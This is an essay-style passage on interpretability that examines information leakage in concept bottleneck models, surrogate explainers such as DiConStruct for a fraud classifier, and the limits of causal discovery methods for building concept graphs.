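Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case where the limit is easy to work out. Each input came from three independent random numbers, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but one of their models had only the first two as concepts. When those two signs agree, which happens half the time, they settle the label. When they differ, the label depends on the third sign, and a guess is right half the time. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%. (The paper puts the maximum at about 83%, but its own network, trained on the two true concepts, reached 75%.)

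That network had an AUC of 0.875, the highest possible with two signs. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. It must have received information about the third sign, and Mahinpei and colleagues found it in the concept scores. Each score predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where an uncontaminated score would give 0.5. The scores still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98.

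This is leakage, and it is possible because a concept score can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the device is suspicious in every payment in the earlier group with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The surrogate could predict "suspicious device" with a probability of 0.95 for the payments that the black box scores 0.8, and 0.75 for the ones it scores 0.2. Both probabilities count as "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. An equation like DiConStruct's, with a bias of −3.03 and a weight of 1.5 on the concept's logit, then turns 0.95 into a score of 0.80 and 0.75 into a score of 0.20. The difference between 0.95 and 0.75 might reflect the delivery address, but the explanation would show the analyst only the device.

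With such graded scores almost every payment has its own combination of values. The groups then have one member each, and the limit disappears.

A surrogate can beat a limit calculated from yes-or-no labels for legitimate reasons. Some devices are more suspicious than others, so a score of 0.95 may correctly indicate a worse device than 0.75 does. The surrogate may also have averaged out mistakes in the labels. In both cases the extra information belongs to the concept. When the limit is beaten, the merchant can conclude only that the labels don't fully account for the scores and that the rest of the information came by another route. That route may also bypass the concept scores, as with ConceptDistil's attention weights or the local version of DiConStruct, which can take the black box's score as an input.

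Leakage may also explain why letting LightGBM's scores shape ConceptDistil's concept model improved fidelity but barely changed concept AUC.

### Leakage without any incentive

Joint training encourages a concept model to encode useful information beyond the concepts themselves, and this can still happen when the concepts are trained first and then frozen. Mahinpei and colleagues removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer was "no" for every image, so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, trained on the frozen concept probabilities, still predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

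The probabilities varied because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. Even among digits that aren't fours, some look more like a four than others. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts. They made each concept by splitting the images of four digits at random and labelling one side "true", then predicted from these concepts whether a digit was odd or even. In this table, "hard" concepts are zeros and ones, and "soft" concepts are graded scores.

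| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores carried more information every time, but even hard scores gave accuracy far above chance. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the named concepts matter for the task, and neither does high fidelity in a surrogate with six soft concepts.

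Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in a method that removes correlations between concepts. They could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others. They also point out that independent concept scores can each contain several unrelated facts. DiConStruct's independence penalty would allow this too, because its noise terms could be perfectly independent while each carried a different fact about the payment that no concept describes.

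### Measuring leakage

Two papers from 2025 measure leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. The uncertainty about B is its entropy, H(B). Parisini and colleagues compare each predicted concept ĉᵢ with its true label cᵢ:

task leakage of concept i = ( I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ) / H(y)

Here y is the label the model predicts, and negative values count as 0. A second score similarly measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

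Concept accuracy and task accuracy can miss leakage. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, two concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained on images of simple 3D shapes both had perfect scores on these measures. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had learned to rely on gradations in the predicted concept scores, which are absent from the true labels because those are only zeros and ones. The leakage scores differed between the two models.

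Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concepts were incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when the final stage was too simple for the task. Global DiConStruct has a simple final stage too, so it may also be prone to leakage. If the black box combines concepts in a more complicated way, the surrogate can reproduce the result only by distorting the concept scores.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, look at all the concepts together:

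leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This measure is the uncertainty about y that remains when the true concepts are known, minus the uncertainty that remains when the predicted concepts are known too. It can detect information carried only by a combination of concept scores, which comparing one concept at a time would miss. The estimate comes from training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates followed the true values in nearly all settings, though a few in the smallest setting were negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

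Replacing y with the black box's score adapts both measures to a surrogate. The merchant would train one model to predict that score from the analysts' labels and another to predict it from the labels plus the surrogate's concept scores. If the second model predicts the score much more accurately, the concept scores contain information that the labels don't.

Shuffling the concept labels before training is a cruder test, but it needs no estimate of entropy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports the results for several models. CBMs with hard concepts stayed at or near chance accuracy, as they should when the labels are meaningless. A "label-free" CBM, which gets its concept labels from another AI model instead of people, was almost as accurate as it was without shuffling. Setting its concepts to typical values for the true class, which should have helped, sharply reduced its accuracy.

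### Why random concepts work so well

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. They studied models that compute concept scores from a frozen network's activations, the numbers in one of its layers. Suppose there are two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two random "concepts":

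- c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂
- c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂

Solving the equations gives a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂) / 7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂) / 7. A final stage that receives c₁ and c₂ can therefore recover both activations and do whatever the original network did with them. If the network adds a₁ and a₂, the final stage only has to compute (4c₁ + c₂) / 7.

Real networks have hundreds of activations that usually vary in far fewer independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are almost certain to be enough to recover them exactly. For curved shapes of m dimensions, the number of concepts needed to approximately preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. In their experiments on four image datasets, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added random concepts, and models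 with the same number of named concepts did only slightly better.

A surrogate needs to reproduce only the black box's output, a single number that one soft concept score can encode. It doesn't need to recover a whole layer, which DiConStruct's six or seven concepts could do only if that layer varied in very few ways.

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of concept scores that don't match their names: learning the concepts from data unlike the data the model will explain, and systematic errors in the concept labels. They tested both on drawings in 36 classes, each drawing showing a single object with a known shape, colour and texture. They also replaced the trained final stage with the correct fixed rule for getting from concepts to classes, to see how much a trained stage can hide.

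| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained final stage | Accuracy, correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

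The trained final stage was nearly perfect in every row, even with concepts on which the fixed rule scored little better than the 3% expected from guessing.

Random errors did almost no harm because they don't favour any kind of image and largely cancel out. They pull the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 but not past it, since a concept that is certainly present still gets the label "present" 75% of the time. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a labelling model reports a boat in every image that contains water, the concept called "boat" will partly mean "water".

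Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a way to test unfamiliar data without concept labels for it. They train a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the images to be explained. If its error rate is e, the measure is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In their experiments, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. A merchant could use it to check whether last year's annotated payments still resemble this year's.

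The paper measures both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the network's activations. The correlation is a less convincing guide to which labels to use. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP), which would make its labels preferable, but the fixed rule did worst with them.

Accurate concepts can also leak. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied two leakage measures from 2025 to the models trained on true labels without added errors. On one measure, the model with perfect concept accuracy had the highest value, 0.56. On the other, by Makonnen and colleagues, it tied with one other model for the lowest, although the values differed little between models. The two evidently measure different things, so a merchant shouldn't rely on only one.

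### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a classifier that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out (sufficiency) and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept (localisation). To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong predictions when all concepts have their true values.

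The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It identified 73.3% of the birds, while a CBM with only the 22 concepts and little leakage identified 47.6%. Concept AUC was almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's final stage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 matched.

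This is good evidence that the leaky model still used the named concepts, but it doesn't show how much of a prediction they explain. Hundreds of small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably came mostly from the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage explains no more and predicts less accurately.

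That reply is strong for a classifier that makes decisions but much weaker for a surrogate. If a surrogate restricted to six concepts reaches a fidelity of only 85%, the merchant still catches as much fraud as before and has learned that the concepts leave a good deal unexplained. Leakage would raise the measured fidelity and hide how much the concepts fail to explain.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, October 2026) shows that the two conditions don't make leakage safe. It proves that correcting a concept can make predictions worse by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

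A hypothetical surrogate shows how this can happen. Suppose the black box's score depends only on whether the device is suspicious. The surrogate gets this concept wrong for 10% of payments, but it also has an unnamed number that marks exactly those payments. Its final stage reverses the concept whenever the mark is on, so its fidelity is perfect. If the mark is unrelated to the score, this surrogate meets both conditions exactly. But when an analyst corrects the concept on a marked payment, the final stage reverses the correct value and the score becomes wrong. Concept attributions can be wrong for the same reason, because DiConStruct also computes them by setting a concept and keeping other quantities fixed.

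Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term would rule out this surrogate, because the term penalises errors that remain after all concepts have been corrected. But people usually correct only a few concepts, and Verghese and colleagues found that the term did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. They added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Using both penalties substantially reduced the harm while preserving accuracy.

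### What each remedy costs

Hard concepts are the easiest to interpret because they are either zero or one, with no values in between. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested them on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while hard ones reduced it to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts. However, hard concepts also prevent fidelity from exceeding the limit. Rounding also works only if the zeros and ones keep their meaning. Under joint training with a weak concept loss, six binary "concepts" could instead encode the black box's score, with the precision of 0.008 calculated above. Training the concept model first, on the concept labels alone, removes the incentive to encode that score.

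A residual path, which lets information bypass the concepts, can bring fidelity close to 100%. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a 2022 proposal by Havasi and colleagues to add such paths to hard CBMs. The paths improved performance but made the models harder to interpret and correct.

Latent concepts are extra, unnamed numbers placed beside the named ones and intended to capture whatever those miss. In their example with three signs, Mahinpei and colleagues added one latent concept for the missing third sign. It didn't reliably represent that sign, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. The two named concepts still leaked information, each predicting the third sign with an AUC of nearly 0.7. An analyst would therefore have had an extra number to interpret and no assurance that the others matched their names.

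Marcou and colleagues learn how the latent numbers vary with the concepts, so that correcting a concept also updates the latent numbers. If a concept's logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a latent number, raising that logit by 2 raises the latent number's expected value by 1. This suits an analyst who is correcting a mistake, because the correction is new evidence about the payment. The method is unsuitable for estimating what the score would have been with a different device, because covariance doesn't distinguish causes from effects. Changing the device concept would also change latent numbers that represent its causes, which an intervention should leave alone.

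With a surrogate, the merchant can calculate how much of a payment's score the concepts don't explain by subtracting the surrogate's score from the black box's, which it already has. If the black box gives 0.80 and a surrogate with hard concepts gives 0.62, the chart can show the concepts' contributions and a separate bar of 0.18 labelled "unexplained". This is simpler than adding a residual network or latent concepts, but it isn't an option for a self-explaining classifier, which has no separate black-box score. Local DiConStruct can instead use the black box's score as an input to the weights, which spreads the 0.18 over the named concepts, where the analyst can't see it.

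The unexplained bars can also help find better concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a gap between soft and hard concepts as a sign that experts should revise the concept set. Analysts could look for what the payments with the largest unexplained parts have in common. If many came from cards that thieves had been testing, "card testing" could become the seventh concept.

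## Where does the causal graph come from, and can fidelity confirm it?

The causal graph that DiConStruct needs for training can come from experts or from a causal discovery algorithm, which estimates it from the concept labels and the black box's scores. Moreira and colleagues used three such algorithms in their experiments and no experts. The six fraud concepts and the score allow about 242 million graphs, even with loops and arrows from the score to the concepts ruled out. Using raw input features would allow far more, which is one reason Moreira and colleagues prefer to run discovery on concepts. But an algorithm can only arrange the concepts it receives, so it won't detect that one is missing.

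### Three discovery algorithms

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works by testing which variables are independent of each other. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain it with a four-variable example, which also works for fraud. Suppose suspicious devices and suspicious emails occur independently, both lead to fast ordering, and fast ordering raises the score. PC recovers this graph as follows:

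1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two that are independent. Here that is the line between device and email.
3. Remove the line between any two that are independent among cases with the same value of a third variable (then of two others, and so on). Among payments with the same ordering speed, neither the device nor the email is related to the score, so both of their lines to the score go.
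4. Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If they were independent without holding the neighbour fixed, both lines must point to it. This gives device → fast ordering ← email.
5. Direct the other lines so that no new pattern of this kind appears. This gives fast ordering → score.

PC assumes that no two measured variables share a hidden cause and that no independence arises by coincidence, as when two effects exactly cancel. Even when these assumptions hold, it often can't direct every line. A chain from device to ordering to score implies the same independences as the reversed chain, so PC would leave both lines undirected. DiConStruct needs a direction for every line, and Moreira and colleagues don't describe how they chose the directions PC left undecided. PC also provides no confidence intervals for its graph, and *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*,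 a tutorial, warns that one wrong independence test can affect the whole structure.

Machine-made concept labels make PC's independence tests likely to go wrong. Suppose the device affects the score only through fast ordering, and each link in this chain holds in 90% of cases. Among payments with fast ordering, 90% have a high score, whatever the device. But if the labels for fast ordering are wrong 20% of the time, many payments labelled "fast" are actually slow. Among payments labelled "fast", 88% of those with a suspicious device have a high score, compared with 35% of those with an ordinary device. PC would therefore keep the line between device and score, and the surrogate would include a direct effect that doesn't exist. Errors on this scale are plausible, because the fraud labels came from concept teachers with a mean AUC of about 76%.

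ICA-LiNGAM makes stronger assumptions, which is why it can determine the direction of every arrow. *Advanced analysis of formulation parameters governing encapsulation efficiency*, a paper on drug delivery, lists the assumptions that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and that the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed. The algorithm uses independent component analysis (ICA) to split the data into separate noise sources, then orders the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones.

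A small example shows why the shape of the noise matters. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be X plus independent noise that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability. Predicting Y from X leaves the noise as the remainder, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves a remainder of 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and of 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This remainder depends on Y, which shows that Y to X is the wrong direction. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, the remainder would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the causal direction would be undetectable.

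Yes-or-no concepts break these assumptions. If A and B are both 0 or 1 and B = 0.5 × A + noise, the noise has to be 0 or 1 when A is 0, and −0.5 or 0.5 when A is 1. The noise therefore depends on A, and the same problem arises in the other direction. ICA-LiNGAM still returns a graph. The drug-delivery paper treats arrows from PC and LiNGAM only as candidates, and treats those that just one method finds with caution.

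NO TEARS avoids searching through graphs one by one. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, give every possible arrow a weight and choose the weights that best predict each variable from the others, measured by squared error. They prevent loops by requiring

trace( exp(W∘W) ) − d = 0

where W is the table of weights, W∘W is the same table with each weight squared, and d is the number of variables. For two variables with weights a in one direction and b in the other, the left side is e^(ab) + e^(−ab) − 2. This is zero only if a or b is zero, so at most one of the two arrows can survive. Zheng and colleagues mention logistic regression as an option for yes-or-no variables, but they study the linear version.

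### Arrows that depend on units

Squared error depends on the units of measurement. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows this for two variables. The total error of the graph X → Y is the variance of X plus the part of Y's variance that X does not explain. This total is smaller when the arrow runs from the variable with less variance to the one with more. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can reverse the direction that gives the smaller error.

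Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, saw this happen in a four-variable simulation. NO TEARS came close to the true graph on the original data, but it reversed an arrow after they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1. They concluded that the method is unsuitable for finding causes, though its inventors had not claimed that it could find them.

Reisach and colleagues attributed the success of NO TEARS in tests to the usual simulated data, in which variance tends to grow from causes to effects. A crude method that sorts the variables by variance matched NO TEARS on such data, and both did far worse after standardisation. In a real protein dataset, the order of variances agreed with the causal order little more often than chance. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022) showed in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* that they could control the resulting graph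 by manipulating the variances, even if they changed only some of them.

For a yes-or-no concept, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases that have it, so the variance is largest at 50%. For any two related concepts taken alone, NO TEARS therefore treats the one further from 50% as the cause. About 84% of the birds have black eyes (a variance of 0.14) and 49% have a perching-like shape (0.25), so the arrow would run from eye colour to body shape. If two concepts are equally common, the direction is a matter of chance.

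The fraud labels are probabilities, so their variance also depends on how confident each concept teacher is. A teacher that can barely recognise suspicious emails gives nearly every payment the same probability. That concept then has low variance, so NO TEARS tends to make it a cause.

### Hidden common causes

All three algorithms assume that the concepts share no hidden causes, and both of Moreira and colleagues' datasets probably violate this assumption. When a bird's nape and back are both black, the cause is its species, not the colour of its nape, and species is not one of the seven concepts. In the fraud data, the concept teachers work from the same transaction features, so one unusual feature can cause errors in several labels at once.

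The choice of payments can also create links between concepts. Suppose suspicious devices and suspicious emails are unrelated, and the black box is uncertain about a payment only if it has exactly one of the two. In a sample of uncertain payments, the two would then be perfectly negatively correlated. The surrogates were trained on a sample of uncertain payments, and Moreira and colleagues suggest that the same data can be used for causal discovery.

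Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, learned a graph over concepts and a classifier's predictions while allowing for hidden causes. Their method needs no surrogate, only concept labels and predictions, and it explains the classifier in general instead of single cases. They used an algorithm called FCI, which removes lines much as PC does but has more ways to mark the ones that remain:

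| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| concept ↔ prediction | A hidden cause affects both, and the concept is not a cause |
| concept o→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |

They first tested it on 5,000 simulated images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label, but circles also made rectangles more likely. They trained a neural network on the images and then left circles out of the list of concepts. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the network's predictions and connected the rectangle to those predictions with a two-headed arrow, which is a sign that an important concept is missing. A distilled CBM without a circle concept could have used the rectangle in place of the circle and given it a large attribution.

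The results on real data are harder to judge because Sani and colleagues had no true graph to compare them with. For a classifier of nine groups of birds, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were most often identified as causes or possible causes across 50 resamples of the data. For a pneumonia classifier, with a dataset of only 239 chest x-rays, the concepts identified most often were three findings that doctors associate with pneumonia. These results are plausible, but the count combines "cause" with "possible cause", so a concept could reach 100% even if no resample ruled out a hidden common cause.

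### The same data with three different effects

Suppose two concepts, such as a suspicious device (A) and fast ordering (B), are each present in half of all payments and agree in 95% of cases. The black box gives a score of 0.9 if B is present and 0.1 if it is not. A may cause B, B may cause A, or a hidden cause, such as a stolen account, may produce both.

| | A causes B | B causes A | Hidden common cause |
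|---|---|---|---|
| B present after do(A := present) | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| B present after do(A := absent) | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Average score after do(A := present) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average score after do(A := absent) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total effect of A | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Fidelity of a perfect surrogate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first column, for example, setting A to present gives an average score of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

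More data would not help to choose between the columns, because the frequencies are the same in all three cases: 47.5% of payments have both concepts, 47.5% have neither, 2.5% have only A, and 2.5% have only B. If A can cause B and also share a hidden cause with it, these frequencies are compatible with any total effect from −0.04 to 0.76.

Given A and B, PC can't direct the line between them, and NO TEARS picks a direction by chance because the variances are equal. FCI would put a circle at both ends of the line, which correctly leaves the direction undecided. The score doesn't help settle the direction either, because B determines the score completely.

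DiConStruct's description suggests that it holds the other concepts fixed when it sets one. If so, A's attribution is 0 under every graph, because the calculation doesn't use the arrow in question.

### Did the discovered graphs fit better?

Moreira and colleagues ran a comparison that bears directly on this. Alongside the three discovered graphs they tested a trivial one, in which every concept has an arrow to the score and none to another concept. These are the test fidelities without the independence penalty:

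| Graph | Birds, global | Birds, local | Fraud network, global | Fraud network, local | LightGBM, global | LightGBM, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 93.8% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| PC | 92.8% | 98.4% | 96.1% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 99.4% |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| NO TEARS | 94.3% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% | 92.2% | 99.4% |

The trivial graph does about as well as the other graphs in every column. Nearly all their differences from it are smaller than the standard deviations, which are between 0.4 and 0.9 points for birds and up to 1.5 points for LightGBM.

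The concepts may still be related, but fidelity can't detect their relations, because the neural network that supplies each concept's noise term can compensate for a missing or wrong arrow. In the earlier invented payment, fast ordering had a logit of 0.3, with −0.5 from noise and 0.8 from the device. The network can keep that logit by setting the noise to 0.3 if we delete the arrow from the device, or to 2.3 if we give the arrow a weight of −2. The concept predictions and the score stay the same in both cases, and so do fidelity and concept accuracy.

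The score, unlike the concepts, has no noise term to make up for a missing arrow, so a graph that cuts an important concept off from the score may lower fidelity. This might be why PC did slightly worse than the rest on two of the three black boxes in the global version. When fidelity is low, it makes sense to check which concepts point to the score, but high fidelity is not evidence that the arrows between concepts are right.

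For their main results, Moreira and colleagues nevertheless chose the graph with the highest sum of fidelity and concept accuracy on validation data. For birds, this selected the NO TEARS graph for the global version, ICA-LiNGAM for the local version, and PC for the local version with the independence penalty. The selection changed with the surrogate, but whether eye colour affects bill shape can't depend on how the surrogate computes its weights. In the local version without the penalty, ICA-LiNGAM scored 173.97 and the trivial graph scored 173.96.

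### Revising the graph with experts

Experts know things that are not in the data. A customer's history, for example, comes before today's payment, so today's device can't have caused it. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the people who defined the concepts should also draw the graph, and then improve it step by step:

1. Train a model that only predicts concepts, to find out how high concept accuracy can get.
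2. Draw a first graph, train DiConStruct with it and measure the results.
3. Stop if fidelity is close to 100%, concept accuracy matches the first model's, and the noise terms are independent.
4. If fidelity and concept accuracy are both low, start again, or remove weak arrows and add more direct causes of the score and of the poorly predicted concepts.
5. If only independence fails, look for missing concepts.

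The last step is sensible, since dependent noise terms may well indicate a missing common cause. The stopping rule is much weaker. In the local version, a graph with no links between concepts reached at least 98.6% fidelity on all three black boxes, so almost any first guess would pass. An expert who wrongly drew A → B in the example above would get perfect results and have no reason to reconsider. The fourth step also favors adding arrows, because extra arrows make the data easier to fit whether or not they are correct.

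Independence is therefore the only remaining criterion that might detect a wrong arrow between concepts. It was evidence in the example with X and Y because the prediction fixed the remainder, which could have turned out to be dependent. But DiConStruct trains its noise terms to be independent. If a stolen account causes both A and B, the surrogate can reproduce their association with an arrow from A to B and keep the two noise terms independent, so it would meet the criterion without including the common cause.

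In general, if the concepts are put in any order, with an arrow from each one to all those after it, some set of equations with independent noise will reproduce the data exactly. Six concepts can be ordered in 720 ways. DiConStruct's equations are less flexible than this requires, so some orders may fit worse than others, but a poor fit could be due to the form of the equations rather than a missing cause.

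The results for the trivial graph also cast doubt on whether the penalty made the noise terms independent. In that graph, each concept prediction depends only on its own noise term, so independent noise would make the predictions independent too. Black napes and black backs surely tend to occur together, so making their predictions independent should reduce concept accuracy. Yet among the global bird surrogates with the penalty, the trivial graph had the highest concept accuracy, 75.9% against 75.0% to 75.4% for the others. The penalty was most likely too weak to have much effect. A merchant could at least check whether the noise terms are independent by training a new discriminator on payments held back from training.

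### Identifiability and tests against chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI systems need the same safeguards as other statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common analysis method found brain activity related to the pictures.

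The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate and asks researchers to state which questions it should answer, which surrogates are allowed, and how to measure their errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed surrogate has the smallest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. In the example with A and B, the question is what score each payment gets, and all three graphs reproduce these scores perfectly. Researchers should therefore report A's total effect as 0.72 or 0, depending on the graph.

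A preference for simplicity doesn't always decide between explanations that predict equally well. The paper's example is a network that copies its input to two internal parts, P and Q, and switches its output on if either part is on. An explanation that mentions only P predicts every output correctly, and so does an equally simple one that mentions only Q. But switching P on while the input is off turns the output on, which the explanation with only Q fails to predict. The same test on Q rules out the explanation with only P, leaving the one that includes both parts.

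The other safeguard is to run the same method on a system from which the relevant structure has been removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT, a language model. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's internal activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of copies of BERT with random weights.

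For a causal graph, the equivalent would be to train surrogates with random graphs that have the same number of arrows. If k of N random graphs fit at least as well as the discovered one, the p-value is (1 + k) / (N + 1), so a discovered graph that fits better than all 20 random graphs would have a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Comparing against the trivial graph is already a mild version of this test, and the discovered graphs don't clearly pass it. The original experiments trained 50 surrogates per graph, so testing 20 random graphs the same way would take another 1,000 surrogates for each version and black box. Even a graph that passed might have passed only because it had the right arrows into the score.

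Switching P on by hand works because P and Q are parts of the network. A and B are properties of payments, and the link between them lies outside the black box. If the merchant changes the device data in a payment, leaves the ordering speed alone and sends it to the black box again, the score will be the same whichever of the three graphs is correct. To find out whether a suspicious device leads to fast ordering, the merchant has to study how customers and thieves behave.

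## Does changing a concept in the surrogate show what the black box would do?

The black box is much easier to study than customers and thieves. As Moreira and colleagues point out, its input is the only possible cause of its score, so no outside factor can affect both. If the merchant alters a payment and runs the classifier again, any change in the score comes from the alteration. There is therefore a definite answer to what the black box would have done with a different payment.

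The guarantee that no outside factor interferes holds for input features but not for concepts. A payment's features determine both the concept predictions and the score, so they are a common cause of the two. A concept may therefore be associated with high scores because the classifier uses it, or because the classifier uses something else that tends to occur with it.

### A surrogate with 96% fidelity and the wrong effects

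DiConStruct's attributions are meant to show what the black box would have done, but they come from changing a concept in the surrogate. DiConStruct never creates a payment with a different device or runs the black box on one.

In the earlier example, a suspicious device (A) and fast ordering (B) are either both present or both absent in 95% of payments, because stolen accounts tend to produce both. The black box gives a payment 0.9 if B is present and 0.1 if it is absent. Suppose the surrogate recognises both concepts perfectly but gives 0.9 if A is present and 0.1 if it is absent, regardless of B.

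| Concepts present | Share of payments | Black box | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 47.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only A | 2.5% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Only B | 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The average error is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so fidelity is 96%, and concept accuracy is 100%. In the surrogate, adding a suspicious device raises the score by 0.8 and adding fast ordering does nothing. If we change one concept in the payment and leave the other alone, the black box's score rises by 0.8 for fast ordering and doesn't change for a suspicious device. Comparing the surrogate with a constant prediction doesn't expose the mistake either. A constant score of 0.5 would be off by 0.4 on every payment, so the surrogate has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.4 = 0.9.

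Smaller mistakes are even harder to notice. A surrogate could divide the effect between the concepts, with a share t going to A:

score = 0.1 + 0.8 × ( t × A + (1 − t) × B )

It then gives a false effect of 0.8t for A, with a fidelity of 1 − 0.04t. A false effect of 0.1 lowers fidelity by only half a percentage point, which is within the standard deviations of the bird experiments.

Training would favour B if the surrogate recognised both concepts equally well, because B gives a fidelity of 100%. But if the surrogate identified B correctly in only 83% of payments, about the average for the fraud concepts, relying on its yes-or-no predictions of B would give a fidelity of only 86%. Relying on a well-recognised A would then match the scores better. Relying on A would also be better if the experts had left fast ordering off the list.

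The merchant could catch this mistake by measuring fidelity only on payments where just one of the two concepts is present. The surrogate is off by 0.8 on each of these, so its fidelity there is 20%. If the concepts always occurred together, there would be no such payments, and the merchant could catch the mistake only by testing the black box on altered inputs.

Rountree and colleagues warn that a concept explanation can look correct without being necessary or sufficient for the output. They train their concept layer to meet three criteria: irrelevant concepts have no effect, relevant ones are enough to reconstruct the output, and the effects of separate concepts add up. The surrogate that relies on A meets all three for its own scores, but it would still mislead an analyst about the black box.

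### Measuring the effect on the black box itself

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that the surrogate gets wrong here. For a classifier f and a yes-or-no concept C,

causal concept effect = average of f(x) under do(C := 1) − average of f(x) under do(C := 0)

Here x is an input produced by a process g, which turns a set of concepts and some noise into an image or a payment. The definition sets one concept and leaves the others as they were, so it gives a direct effect. (Goyal and colleagues note that this is impossible for some concepts, such as two that exclude each other.)

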